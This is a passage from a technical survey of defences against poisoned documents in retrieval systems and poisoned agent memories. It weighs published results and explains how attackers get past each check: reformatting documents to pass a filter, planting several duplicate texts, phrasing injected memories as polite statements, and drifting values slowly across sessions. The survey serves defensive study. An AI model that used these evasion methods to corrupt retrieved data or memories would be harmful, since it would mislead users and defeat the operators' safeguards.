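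The method was tested on 25 attack scenarios, one of which was uninformative because the violation didn't recur. It identified the planted document in 21 of the other 24 (87.5%) and raised no false alarms in 14 benign scenarios. The three misses all involved health records, and in each the gpt-oss-20b model kept writing patient identifiers after the planted document was removed.

The samples are small, so 21 successes in 24 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to 97%, and zero false alarms in 14 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 19%. A benign scenario with no violation ends at step 1, before the method tests any document, so it provides little evidence about whether the method would wrongly flag a harmless document.

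The published result comes from the last of six runs. Between runs, the researchers changed the voting rule and swapped a test document. Two earlier runs had one false alarm each. The paper describes the sixth run as the first to meet all three of its criteria: at least 80% of attacks detected, fewer than 10% false alarms, and a statistically significant advantage over a rival method. But by the paper's own figures, the second, third and fourth runs also met the first two criteria, and their lead over the rival, which detected nothing, was almost certainly large enough to meet the third.

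The number of times the method must run the whole pipeline depends on where the poisoned document ranks. It takes six runs if the document ranks first and 276 if it ranks last in a store of 91. If it ranked last in a corpus of a million, the method would need about three million runs. A retrieval log shortens the search by limiting it to documents the agents retrieved. Three agents that each retrieve three texts in a session retrieve at most nine documents, and checking all nine takes 30 runs.

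The method can also miss planted documents that duplicate one another. If two of them each suffice to cause the violation, removing either leaves the other in place, so the method flags neither. The five texts per question in *PoisonedRAG* could evade it this way. Ahad and colleagues suggest testing combinations, but nine documents have 511 combinations. Removing everything from one writer or one upload at a time would require fewer tests and could be tried first.

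### Tracing a wrong answer from a user's report

Counterfactual testing reruns the agents for each suspect. RAGForensics, Zhang and colleagues' tracing tool, has a language model read the suspects instead. When a user reports a question and the wrong answer it received, the tool retrieves the top k texts for that question and asks the model whether each one steers the reader towards the reported answer. It removes the texts that do and retrieves again until it has k texts the model considers harmless.

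In tests with three attacks on three collections, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of clean ones. Against attackers who knew how it worked, these figures rose to 4.7% and 4.3%. After the flagged texts are removed, the tool asks the system the same question again. If the wrong answer persists, the researchers attribute it to the model and not to poisoning. If the answer changes, a removed text had influenced it, but that text could have been an honest page with an outdated price. The tool doesn't cover attacks that cause random errors instead of an answer the attacker chose.

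Ahad and colleagues report that RAGForensics detected none of their policy-styled documents, which they attribute to the documents passing every content classifier. But RAGForensics checks whether a text leads to the reported output, as these documents do, rather than whether it looks harmful. The result may therefore depend on how the researchers adapted the tool to a three-agent pipeline.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) present RAGOrigin in *Who Taught the Lie?*, partly because they found that its predecessor, RAGForensics, fails when attackers disguise the link between a text and the answer. RAGOrigin first decides how far down the ranking to look. It gives the model the first k texts, then the next k, and so on, and stops when half of the groups tested so far do not produce the wrong answer. If k = 5 and five planted texts fill the first group, the second group produces a different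 answer and the search stops at ten texts.

RAGOrigin then scores each of those texts by averaging three standardised measures: the text's similarity to the question, how well it helps a model predict the question, and how well it helps the model predict the wrong answer. A fixed threshold would be unreliable because the number of planted texts is unknown and the scores vary with the attack, so RAGOrigin divides the texts into two clusters and treats the higher-scoring one as poisoned. One cluster will score higher even when no text is poisoned, so the tool needs separate evidence that poisoning took place.

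Both tools also depend on honest reports, an assumption the RAGOrigin paper states. If a customer reports the shop's correct answer, 30 days, as wrong, RAGForensics would probably flag the genuine returns policy. It instructs its model to ignore whether the reported answer is true, and the policy does lead to that answer. A member of staff should check the answer before anyone starts a trace.

After tracing the fault to the right passage, the operator must decide how much to remove. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) argues that quarantining whole passages discards a lot of sound information, and proposes tracing the fault to the exact characters responsible. It also warns that a short poisoned span left in place may work again after the operator re-splits or re-indexes the text. For the same reason, deleting a passage from the index is not enough if the original file stays in the folder the shop uses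 to rebuild the index.

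## What does comparing the retrieved passages with one another add?

A monitor that relies on records of who wrote each passage, when, and in which session can detect little when those records are missing or misleading. A system can also compare the top k retrieved passages with one another. It can look for passages that are too similar, one that contradicts the rest, or one whose removal changes the answer.

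Comparing the retrieved passages shows that they disagree, but not which one is right. In the electronics shop's top three, the returns policy gives 30 days for laptops, the forum post gives 90, and the third passage is about phones. Most of the methods below resolve such conflicts by accepting the answer that more passages support, so they need most passages to be legitimate.

### Answering from each passage separately

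A model normally reads all k retrieved passages together, so one false passage can affect how it interprets the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which avoids this by having the model answer the question from each passage separately. A planted passage can then corrupt only the answer that came from it, and the system combines the separate answers into a final one.

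The difficulty is in combining answers written in free text. "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer, but a simple vote would count them separately. RobustRAG's keyword method works as follows:

1. The model answers from each passage, or replies that it doesn't know.
2. The system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer, so repeating a word gains an attacker nothing.
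3. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches μ = min(αn, β), where n is the number of passages that produced an answer.
4. The model answers the question again from the surviving keywords, without the passages.

For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. If all ten passages produce an answer, μ is 2, and a keyword that appears in only one answer drops out. If five or fewer produce an answer, μ is at most 1, and the same keyword stays in. In the shop's case, only the policy and the forum post answer the question, so both "30 days" and "90 days" reach the final prompt and the model has to choose between them.

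A second method, for longer answers, works one token at a time. The model predicts the next token from each passage separately, and the system adds up each token's probabilities. No passage can add more than 1 to any token's total. If the top token leads the next by more than a set margin, the system uses it. Otherwise it uses the token the model would have chosen without any passages.

The tests used 100 questions per question-answering dataset and ten passages from Google Search for each question, one of them planted. With the Mistral-7B model on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, the *PoisonedRAG* attack succeeded 80% of the time without a defence and 15% with the keyword method. Without an attack, accuracy was 69% for the undefended system and 71% with the keyword method. Across tasks, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer as the undefended system. Each of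 its ten prompts contained only one passage, which kept the increase below tenfold.

Isolation should work badly when an answer depends on combining two passages, and Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work. In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) tested a simplified version of RobustRAG on the multi-hop questions of HotpotQA. Under attack, it answered 5% of 100 questions correctly in one run, but 53% of 30 questions in a second run with the same voting rule, and 67% after tuning. They could not reconcile the two runs, so it is still unclear how much isolation lowers accuracy on such questions.

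### What the certificate guarantees

RobustRAG's main attraction is that it can certify some answers. Xiang and colleagues can prove that these answers stay correct no matter what an attacker writes in k′ planted passages, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

The proof is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where each passage casts one vote. The planted passages push out the k′ lowest-ranked honest ones, which leaves k − k′ honest votes. Let v₁ be the number of those votes for the leading answer and v₂ the number for the runner-up. The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up, so the result is safe if

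v₁ − v₂ > k′

If one of ten retrieved passages is planted, nine honest votes remain. A six-to-three lead among those nine is safe, but the planted passage's vote can turn a five-to-four lead into a tie.

When answers are compared by keyword, those from the unpoisoned passages determine which words will always reach the threshold and which never can. The attacker controls only whether the words just below the threshold reach it. The certification procedure tries every combination of these words, generates the answer each would lead to, and records the worst. With one planted passage in ten, it certified 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, 31% to 38% of short-answer questions on RealtimeQA, and 26% to 36% on Natural Questions.

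These are worst-case figures, so accuracy under the attacks tried was higher. The procedure also needs clean passages and the correct answer, so an operator can run it beforehand on test questions but can't use it to certify the answer a customer is about to receive.

The guarantee depends on the minority assumption, which Xiang and colleagues state as a requirement that useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. Honest passages that don't help answer the question don't count. Suppose eight of ten passages are honest, but only one of them, the returns policy, covers laptop returns. The two planted passages then outvote it two to one. When half of the ten passages were malicious, the certified share fell to zero.

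### Three places out of five

Suppose the shop retrieves five passages about laptop returns, of which three say 90 days and two say 30. An attacker may have planted the three if the true policy is 30 days, or the two if it is 90. A method that considers only how the passages agree would keep the same three in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them. Better clustering can't solve this, because the system needs other information, such as who wrote the passages or what the model learned in training.

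*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested each level of poisoning at k = 5 by directly controlling the number of planted passages for 100 target questions from Natural Questions. Its system reorders passages by a trust score, then has three language models vote on the answer. The table compares its results with an ideal vote in which every honest passage states the correct answer.

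| Planted passages | Honest passages | Ideal majority vote | Measured attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Correct | 2% |
| 1 | 4 | Correct | 13% |
| 2 | 3 | Correct | 42% |
| 3 | 2 | Wrong | 60% |
| 4 | 1 | Wrong | 81% |
| 5 | 0 | Wrong | 99% |

The real system failed before planted passages made up a majority of the results. One likely reason is that some honest passages don't state the answer. The trust score was another problem, because it favours passages that share many words with the rest of the results. Mohanty and colleagues had expected planted passages to start scoring higher than honest ones when they made up 50% of the results. This happened at 21% on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO. A formula based on how much vocabulary each group shares failed to predict these thresholds, so an operator would have to measure the threshold on its own corpus.

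In the *PoisonedRAG* experiments, planted texts filled nearly all of the top five places, which leaves a majority method almost nothing honest to find.

### Retrieving more passages first

One response is to retrieve extra passages so that legitimate ones can outnumber planted ones. RAGuard, the October 2025 filter by Cheng and colleagues, retrieves 15 passages when the model needs five. Five planted texts could have filled the whole context, but they make up only a third of the 15 candidates.

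This dilution does little by itself, because the model still receives only five passages. If the planted texts rank first and the filters miss all of them, the model receives the same five as before. RAGuard's protection therefore comes mostly from its perplexity and similarity filters, which don't compare the passages with one another.

Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard on five datasets against six attacks, two of them adaptive, and report that it held up against both. They also offer a theorem. If x is the probability that a retrieved text is poisoned and survives the filters, and x is below 1/2, then

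accuracy ≥ 1 − e^(−ck), where c = (1/3)(1/2 − x)²x

As printed, this bound guarantees very little. The largest value of c is 1/162, at x = 1/6, which gives a minimum accuracy of about 3% when k = 5. The guarantee also falls towards zero as the poison disappears. Standard bounds of this type divide by x where this one multiplies by it, so the formula may be a misprint.

The theorem also multiplies the three filters' miss rates, which is valid only if the filters fail independently. If the same well-written text gets past all of them, the true survival rate is higher than the product.

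### Answering again with one passage removed

A different system, also called RAGuard, looks for the passage that is changing the answer. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, published in July 2026, have the model answer from all k passages and then once more with each passage left out. Each passage gets the score

Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔHᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without passage i. ΔHᵢ is how much removing passage i reduces the model's uncertainty. In the main experiments, the system discards the highest-scoring passage and answers from the rest.

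The scoring method needs no examples of poison and no correct answers to compare with. But with k = 5, it takes six passes through the model, where an ordinary system takes one. A local model can process the six passes together, which saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

Kumar and colleagues poisoned 5% to 30% of a 1,000-sample Natural Questions test. They also trained the retriever to rank false passages lower. At 10% poisoning, the attack success rate was 7.2% with that training alone. The removal step brought the measured rate to zero in every configuration they completed. The share of questions with the right passage in the top five stayed within three percentage points of the clean baseline.

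Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the attack was fairly weak. Each poisoned passage was a language model's false rewrite of one correct passage, and the attacker did not optimise it against the retriever. They have not yet tested the system against *PoisonedRAG*. Several planted texts making the same claim would be a harder case, as they are for Counterfactual Composition Testing, because removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged.

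The score can also penalise a passage for being the only one that answers the question. Suppose the shop retrieves its returns policy and four clean pages on other subjects. Removing the policy changes the answer from "30 days" to "I don't know", while removing any other page changes nothing. The policy therefore gets the highest score, and the system discards it. The uncertainty term can only add to a score, so it can't prevent this, even if, as Kumar and colleagues argue, the model becomes more certain only when a poisoned passage is removed.

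In the same paper, with no defence in place, the poisoned passages had no success against BM25, a standard keyword retriever, at poisoning levels of 5% to 20%, and succeeded 1.1% of the time at 30%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these passages exploit embeddings in particular, and use the result to mark the limits of their threat model. The result doesn't show that keyword search is safe in general. Sung and colleagues' planted texts took several of the top ten places even when the retriever combined keyword and semantic search.

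### Grouping passages with a second embedding model

Planted text that an attacker has tuned to one embedding model might look out of place under another. The first layer of TRIS, which Munir and colleagues published in September 2026, uses this idea. It retrieves 50 passages, embeds them again with a different model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest cluster.

The second layer discards passages whose opening words overlap heavily with the question. An optional third layer uses a language model to answer the question from its own knowledge, then drops any passage that clearly contradicts that answer. In the recommended setting, the third layer runs only when the first two disagree.

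Munir and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three datasets, with five planted texts per question and GPT-3.5-turbo as the model. The results in this table are for an attacker who did not know about the defence.

| Dataset | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, TRIS | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack, undefended | Accuracy under attack, TRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
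| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 33% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 13% | 58% |
| MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 32% | 76% |

Comparing passages contributed little to these figures. On Natural Questions, the attack success rate was 33% with clustering alone, 4% with the check on opening words alone, and 3% with both. The second embedding model made no measurable difference either. Against an adaptive attacker, the result was 33% when Munir and colleagues clustered with the retriever's own embeddings and 32% when they used the independent model. They report this as a negative result about their own design.

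That adaptive attacker knew the type of defence in use, but not its settings, and adjusted the planted texts accordingly. Against these texts, the second layer removed almost nothing. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 45% of the time with no defence and 32% with the first two layers. Turning on the third layer for every question reduced the success rate to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per query to a system that otherwise took about 0.35 seconds.

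The third layer works only when the model can answer the question without retrieval. Munir and colleagues tested it on ten questions about events after the model's training, and it abstained from judging the passages for all ten. This is a sensible way to fail, since it discarded no honest passages. But a shop uses retrieval to supply information the model lacks, such as the shop's returns policy, so the layer that was most effective against the adaptive attacker would usually abstain there.

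The system also failed at k = 5, where attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% from k = 10 upwards. Munir and colleagues attribute this to clustering being unreliable with so few passages. A simpler explanation is that the five planted texts filled all five places, leaving no cluster of legitimate passages to keep.

TRIS did not clearly outperform earlier defences either. Adaptive attacks succeeded 20% and 30% of the time against TrustRAG with its optional language-model check switched on, compared with 27% and 33% against the full TRIS. Each figure comes from only 30 questions, and Munir and colleagues withdrew any claim that TRIS had an advantage in this comparison.

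### Measuring distance from a consensus

RAGSentinel looks for passages that push a model in a different direction from the rest. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, use a separate language model, called the surrogate, whose internal states they can read. The system works in four steps:

1. The surrogate reads the question alone and then the question with each passage. The change in its internal state, δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀, represents the effect of passage i.
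2. The system subtracts the average change, which removes what the passages have in common because they are on the same topic.
3. It finds the geometric median of what remains, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the passages.
4. It discards passages far from that point or from their nearest neighbours, and gives the answering model at most half of the original passages, rounded up.

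The median serves the same purpose here as in HubScan's scoring, but it protects only against a minority of planted passages. Suppose each passage's effect is a single number, with three honest passages at 0, 1 and 2 and two planted ones at 50. The median is 2, which is an honest passage's value. If a third planted passage at 50 replaced the honest one at 2, the median would be 50.

Quan and colleagues prove that the method recovers a poison-free context if fewer than half the passages are planted, the genuine ones point in a similar direction, and every planted passage lies clearly apart from every genuine one. The last condition assumes much of what a defender would want to establish. They acknowledge that not every false document will satisfy it.

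The shop could easily fail the condition about honest passages, since four pages on phones, repairs, deliveries and holidays give no common answer on laptop returns. With every majority method, an honest page can also be the outlier, even when there is no attacker. If the shop shortens its returns period to 14 days but leaves three old pages in the corpus, the page with the new policy conflicts with the consensus.

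Quan and colleagues tested RAGSentinel on the same three datasets as TRIS, with three families of language model. They report consistently low attack success, accuracy comparable to an undefended system and little overhead, although the surrogate has to run k + 1 times per query. RAGSentinel also kept its advantage against three adaptive attacks in which the attackers knew the method but had no access to the surrogate. Lacking that access may not hinder attackers much, because the surrogate can be any public model and the paper reports that the choice makes little difference.

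### Do layers add up?

Three independent checks that each miss one planted text in five would together miss fewer than one in a hundred. This makes layered defences attractive, but the calculation doesn't hold if the same text can get past several checks for the same reason.

Mohanty and colleagues' TriShieldRAG has three layers. The first screens each document for suspicious wording and formatting. The second scores the retrieved passages by trust, weighting source at 0.45, consistency with the other passages at 0.35 and relevance at 0.20. In the third layer, models from Anthropic, Mistral and Meta read the remaining passages and vote. If no two agree, the system drops the least trusted third of the passages, retrieves again and holds one more vote.

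They ran it on the full Natural Questions and HotpotQA collections, using 100 questions from each, k = 5, and the five texts per question published with *PoisonedRAG*.

| Attack success rate | Natural Questions, non-adaptive | Natural Questions, adaptive | HotpotQA, non-adaptive | HotpotQA, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79% | 56% | 89% | 86% |
| TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% | 10% | 85% |

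The adaptive attacker kept the same false passages, changed only the documents' formatting, and had no access to the retriever. All 500 documents for the Natural Questions test then passed the first layer. Before the change, each had scored exactly 0.500, the lowest score that layer would block, and the whole score came from a single indicator. One narrow check had therefore caused the fall from 79% to 1%.

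If the attacker uses whichever formatting works better in each case, the defence lowered the attack's success rate from 79% to 62% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 85% on HotpotQA. That is little improvement for up to six model calls per question. Mohanty and colleagues describe the defended system as worse than no defence on Natural Questions because they compare the 62% with 56%, the success rate of the reformatted attack without the defence. But an attacker facing no defence would have no reason to change the formatting.

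The other two layers failed together because both relied on the same retrieved passages. The trust score failed even though the experiment gave it unrealistic help by labelling the planted documents as poisoned. The vote failed because all three models read the same text. Even models from different companies do not give independent answers if they have all read the same false statement. When all five passages were planted, the models' average agreement was 0.96, the highest recorded, and 99% of attacks succeeded. RobustRAG's separate answers are closer to independent, but three planted passages can still outvote two genuine ones.

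Even without an attack, the vote discarded a legitimate passage in 11 of 100 questions. The models sometimes worded the same correct answer differently, and the system treated this as disagreement.

Combining defence layers can work better than using one alone when the layers use different information. Against an attacker who knew the retriever's parameters, clustering alone reduced the attack success rate against TRIS from about 74% to 57%, and a check against the model's own knowledge alone reduced it to about 71%, but the two together reduced it to 27.8%. On HotpotQA, however, with an attacker who did not know the retriever, adding the knowledge check to the first two layers raised the rate from 12% to 31%. Munir and colleagues attribute the increase to the check discarding benign passages.

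The order of the layers also matters, because a vote can succeed only if an earlier step has reduced the planted passages to a minority. Adding more voters afterwards doesn't change what they read. Munir and colleagues suggest using TRIS as a filter before RobustRAG but have not tested the combination. The combination would still need enough genuine passages on the subject to outnumber any planted ones that got through the filter, and the shop has only one page about laptop returns.

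## Which checks work on an agent's own memory?

The shop has only one page about laptop returns, and an agent's memory often has even less to compare. Suppose the shop's agent remembers customers between visits. It may hold one short entry with a customer's delivery address, and nothing else in its memory can confirm or contradict it. The agent wrote the entry after a conversation, and no member of staff approved it. If the address is wrong, nobody will notice until the customer orders again, perhaps months later.

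Checks that compare memories with one another work best when the agent has many records of similar tasks. For single facts, the most promising results come from a system that combines strict rules about what the agent may save with a second check at retrieval. Its developers tested it only against attackers who did not know about it.

### Comparing lines of reasoning

A poisoned memory can look harmless until a particular situation arises. A note to deal with urgent-looking emails first is sensible advice until one of those emails is a phishing attempt. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, cite a benchmark in which detectors built on language models missed 66% of poisoned memories when they judged each one alone. A-MemGuard instead compares what the agent would do with each memory:

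1. The agent retrieves four memories related to the query.
2. For each memory separately, the model explains how it would respond, then reduces the explanation to a chain of entities and relations.
3. A language model reads all four chains and writes a consensus plan.
4. The same model compares each chain with the plan, and the system discards any memory whose chain doesn't fit.
5. The system keeps the rejected chains in a separate store of "lessons". Before the agent acts, it checks its plan against them and revises the plan if it resembles one.

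The defence includes the lessons because an agent can save the result of its own mistake and later treat it as a precedent. Wei and colleagues found that planting records in an undefended agent's memory became easier with each round of interaction.

They tested the system against AgentPoison on health-record tasks and on general questions that need several facts to answer. Each table cell shows the attack success rate without the defence, then with it. DPR and REALM are retrievers.

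| Model and retriever | Health records, at retrieval | Health records, final result | General questions, at retrieval | General questions, final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 20.0% → 2.0% | 36.0% → 23.3% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 37.5% → 0% | 48.1% → 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 12.8% | 25.0% → 5.9% | 28.2% → 18.0% |
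| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% → 0% | 100% → 6.4% | 31.6% → 17.9% | 53.8% → 34.4% |

The abstract of *A-MemGuard* and its ICML listing both claim that the defence cuts attack success by over 95%. That figure matches the retrieval-stage results in the health-record tests, but none of the eight final results. In the final results, attack success fell by 64% to 94% on health records and by 11% to 36% on general questions. Against the query-only MINJA attack, the success rate fell from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama.

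In the first row, planted records got past the check in only 2% of health-record cases, yet 36% of the tasks still ended as the attacker wanted. This may be because the final measure also counts some of the agent's ordinary mistakes, which would explain why it exceeded the retrieval figure on general questions even with no defence in place. If so, the defence stops more attacks than the final column suggests.

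Without an attack, the defence's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 11.7 percentage points to a gain of 14.1. Accuracy on health records fell in three of the four configurations. Most of those percentages are multiples of 1/47, which suggests that each test had only 47 questions.

The health-record agent used about 7,800 tokens with the defence and 3,600 without it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes A-MemGuard as a check that runs before the agent saves a memory and slows the system by about 15%. This doesn't match the design or the overhead that Wei and colleagues report.

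Wei and colleagues also tried versions that needed less compute, which compared embeddings of the chains against a fixed threshold. When they limited each chain's distance from the average, 72% to 100% of attacks still succeeded across the five limits they tested. A clustering method could keep the planted records out, but accuracy fell to about 40%. They chose a language model as judge partly because it needs no such threshold.

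### When there is no consensus

A-MemGuard's effectiveness depends heavily on how many related memories it retrieves. In one health-record configuration, the final attack success rate was 42% with two retrieved memories, 36% with four and 4% with eight. Accuracy rose from 47% to 66% over the same range. Some facts, such as a customer's delivery address, may have only one entry. The benchmark *MemForm* (2026) uses an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips the comparison for a single record because there is nothing to compare it with.

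Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) go further in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, arguing that consensus doesn't apply to memories of facts at all. A model can compare the steps in two records of how the agent handled a refund, but a delivery address and a preference for email contain no steps to compare, and neither bears on the other. They did not run A-MemGuard to test this claim, but the shop's case supports it. If the agent retrieves the address along with three unrelated preferences, the address is the only memory that helps with a delivery and may look like the outlier.

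Consensus can also reject a true change, such as a customer's new address, just as it could reject the shop's new returns period.

According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, A-MemGuard works when an attacker plants few entries but fails when the planted entries become the majority and so determine the consensus. Wei and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that only a small fraction of the memory is malicious. Even if that is true, malicious entries could still be most of the four memories retrieved for a particular query.

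Ahad and colleagues report the worst result for A-MemGuard. It blocked eight of ten legitimate compliance documents but only half of the 14 poisoned documents written to look like policies. The sample is small, and eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The result also comes from researchers who were proposing three defences of their own.

They blame validators tuned to the wording of obvious attacks, but A-MemGuard, as Wei and colleagues describe it, compares reasoning and has no such tuning. A more likely cause is that policies on different subjects lead to different reasoning, so almost any policy can look like an outlier. The test is better evidence of how A-MemGuard works on a policy library than on the task records it was built for.

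### Trust scores and time decay

A system can also score each memory separately. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an agent that answers questions about health records and keeps one shared memory store for all hospital staff. The attacker is an ordinary user who tries to make the agent return one patient's data in place of another's.

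Before the agent saves a memory, a guard gives it a trust score between 0 and 1. The guard checks whether the agent's code is safe and relevant to the question, and whether the answer matches the known correct one. The system lowers the score if it finds dangerous code or wording that redirects one patient's record to another. It saves the memory only if the score is high enough.

At retrieval, the system lowers a memory's trust score more the older the memory is. It leaves out memories that score below a threshold or match known attack patterns, and ranks the rest by trust and similarity to the query.

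Sunil and colleagues ran 101 attack queries with each of two models. In each run, the same model served as both agent and guard.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate memories | 23 | 151 |
| Rejected | 23 | 69 |
| Saved | 0 | 82 |
| Saved and poisoned | 0 | 54 |
| Scores of rejected memories | 0 to 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Scores of saved memories | None saved | All 1.0 |

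With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected everything, including harmless memories. With Gemini, it saved 54 poisoned memories and 28 harmless ones, all with the same score. Sunil and colleagues conclude that this kind of defence needs a carefully calibrated threshold, but no threshold could have separated these poisoned memories from the harmless ones. If each attack query produced one candidate, the filter saved 53% of the poisoned memories and 56% of the harmless ones, so its score carried almost no information about which were poisoned.

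The guard did this badly even though it had the correct answers to compare with, which a working hospital would not have.

Rejecting everything also weakens security, because genuine records help protect the agent from attacks. In the same study, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty and about 7% when it already held a few relevant genuine records.

Time decay filtered nothing in either run. One memory was empty, and in the other every entry stayed above the retrieval threshold of 0.5. Longer use might not help much either. Suppose trust halves every 90 days:

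effective trust = initial trust × 2^(−age in days / 90)

With decay, a poisoned memory that starts with a score of 1.0 stays above 0.5 for three months, while a genuine year-old record of a patient's allergy that also started at 1.0 has fallen to 0.06 and drops out. Decay suits information that goes out of date, such as a meeting time, but age is poor evidence of poisoning because an attacker's entry may be the newest in the store.

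As a better check for this attack, Sunil and colleagues suggest comparing any claimed change of patient identity with a fixed database. The shop could likewise check delivery addresses against the customer's account.

### Rules for saving and a screen at retrieval

Torres and colleagues propose AM-Sentry for an office assistant that reads email and calendar invitations. The attacker can only send the assistant messages. AM-Sentry applies a rule when the assistant tries to save something and a screen when the assistant retrieves something.

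The saving rule comes in three levels. The lowest, S1, asks a language model whether the information will be useful. S2 has the model score four properties, then calculates usefulness U and vulnerability V:

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

Here u is the expected future use, r is reliability, t is the type of content and o is its origin. Instructions have a t of 1.0, contact details 0.1 and facts 0. A statement from the user has an o of 1.0 and one from an untrusted email 0.2. The agent saves the memory if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6.

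An instruction in an untrusted email has a V of 0.8, so S2 rejects it. But a claim in the same email that a supplier's address has changed has a V of only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Even with a reliability of 0, the claim passes if the model rates it as essential, because U is then 0.6. S2 therefore gives little protection against false factual claims.

S3 closes much of this gap with a seven-item checklist, on which higher scores are safer. The system rejects any memory that scores below 0.6 on potential for harm, which includes redirecting the user's messages. It combines the other items into a final score:

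F = 0.6 × (sensitivity + source trust) / 2 + 0.4 × (the average of the other four items)

Those four items cover whether the text contradicts other memories, gives instructions, can be verified, and has a clear future use. If F is at least 0.4, a second model checks the scores and the source details for signs that the text manipulated the first model.

At retrieval, the screen drops memories that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, or contain unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. It also drops memories that contain instructions, though it may keep instructions from a trusted source.

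Torres and colleagues tested five memory systems with four language models in 16 attack scenarios, repeating each five times. The agents started with memories of a simulated working week. Without a defence, they saved the planted information about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. The results below are averages for planted messages phrased as polite statements, which were the hardest to detect.

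| Measure | GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted information saved under S3 | 15% | 77% |
| Attack succeeded with S3 and the screen | Below 12% | 20% |

The two less strict rules, S1 and S2, did much worse alone. Under S1, GPT-5.4-mini admitted about 97% of the planted memories and DeepSeek about 80%. Under S2, GPT-5.4-mini's lowest admission rate was 71%. Adding the retrieval screen improved both rules and brought them to about the same level. With Llama, S3 admitted most of the planted memories, so the screen must account for much of the protection, although Llama was also the model least likely to act on them without a defence.

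An ordinary injection detector would not have been a substitute. One that used a ChatGPT model caught 85% of the planted messages written as commands but only 6% of those written as polite statements.

The checks reduced usefulness only slightly in these tests. Torres and colleagues measured how closely answers matched a reference on a scale from 0 to 1. With the A-Mem memory system, the score fell by 0.01 to 0.04 under S3 or the retrieval screen for most models. With Llama, it fell at every level because the model rejected too many legitimate memories. The test included deadlines and contact details that changed during the week, and a filter that flags contradictions could easily reject such genuine updates. A small average drop can still include a few harmful rejections, such as rejecting a supplier's real change of address.

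Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition, covered only email and calendar invitations, and left adaptive attackers to future work. TriShieldRAG lost most of its protection when its attacker adapted, so AM-Sentry's figures may not hold against an attacker who knows its checklist.

### Harm that appears sessions later

Even a good check can fail if it looks at the wrong moment. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, models an agent that writes to memory when a session ends and reads from it before the next. With W for writing and R for retrieval, the process is

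M_t = W(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = R(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Text that arrives in session 4 is in the agent's memory after that session, so it can't affect the agent as a memory until session 5. The agent's behaviour in session 5 then enters memory too, and the effects can accumulate.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* concludes that an auditor has to examine several sessions together, because a poisoned memory is saved in one session and causes harm in another. *Hidden in Memory* describes false memories about a user that lie dormant and resurface in several later conversations. *MemPoison* finds that checks made when a memory is saved let through some records that become harmful only when a later trigger activates them.

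Researchers at the University of Calgary studied how long attacks take to become apparent, using 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a sequence of steps by an agent with memory. The attacks were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. One of the researchers summarises the results for general readers in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. Slow-drift and backdoor attacks could pass evaluations that looked at one step at a time, and became apparent only in later interactions. The summary shows how such checks can fail, but not how often each check would miss an attack.

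Suppose the shop's agent remembers a refund limit that rises by 5% in each of 20 sessions, ending 165% higher. A check that allows changes of up to 10% from the previous value would miss this slow drift because each step is within the allowance. A check that applies the same 10% allowance to the limit staff originally approved would raise an alert at the second step, when the total rise reaches 10.25%.

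Test length matters for the same reason. In the 20-session experiment by Ahad and colleagues, 64% of document-model combinations had reached a 100% violation rate by session 5. A one-session test could have missed much of that.

A monitor can also check the order of an agent's actions. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied agents that call a memory tool to look up where to send information. A successful attack had to make the agent recall a stored fact before it sent an email. An assistant that looks up a colleague's address before writing to her takes the same two steps, so an operator would need to test this signature on ordinary traffic. The signature also depends on a visible call to the memory tool, which HERMES would not produce because it loads its memory automatically.

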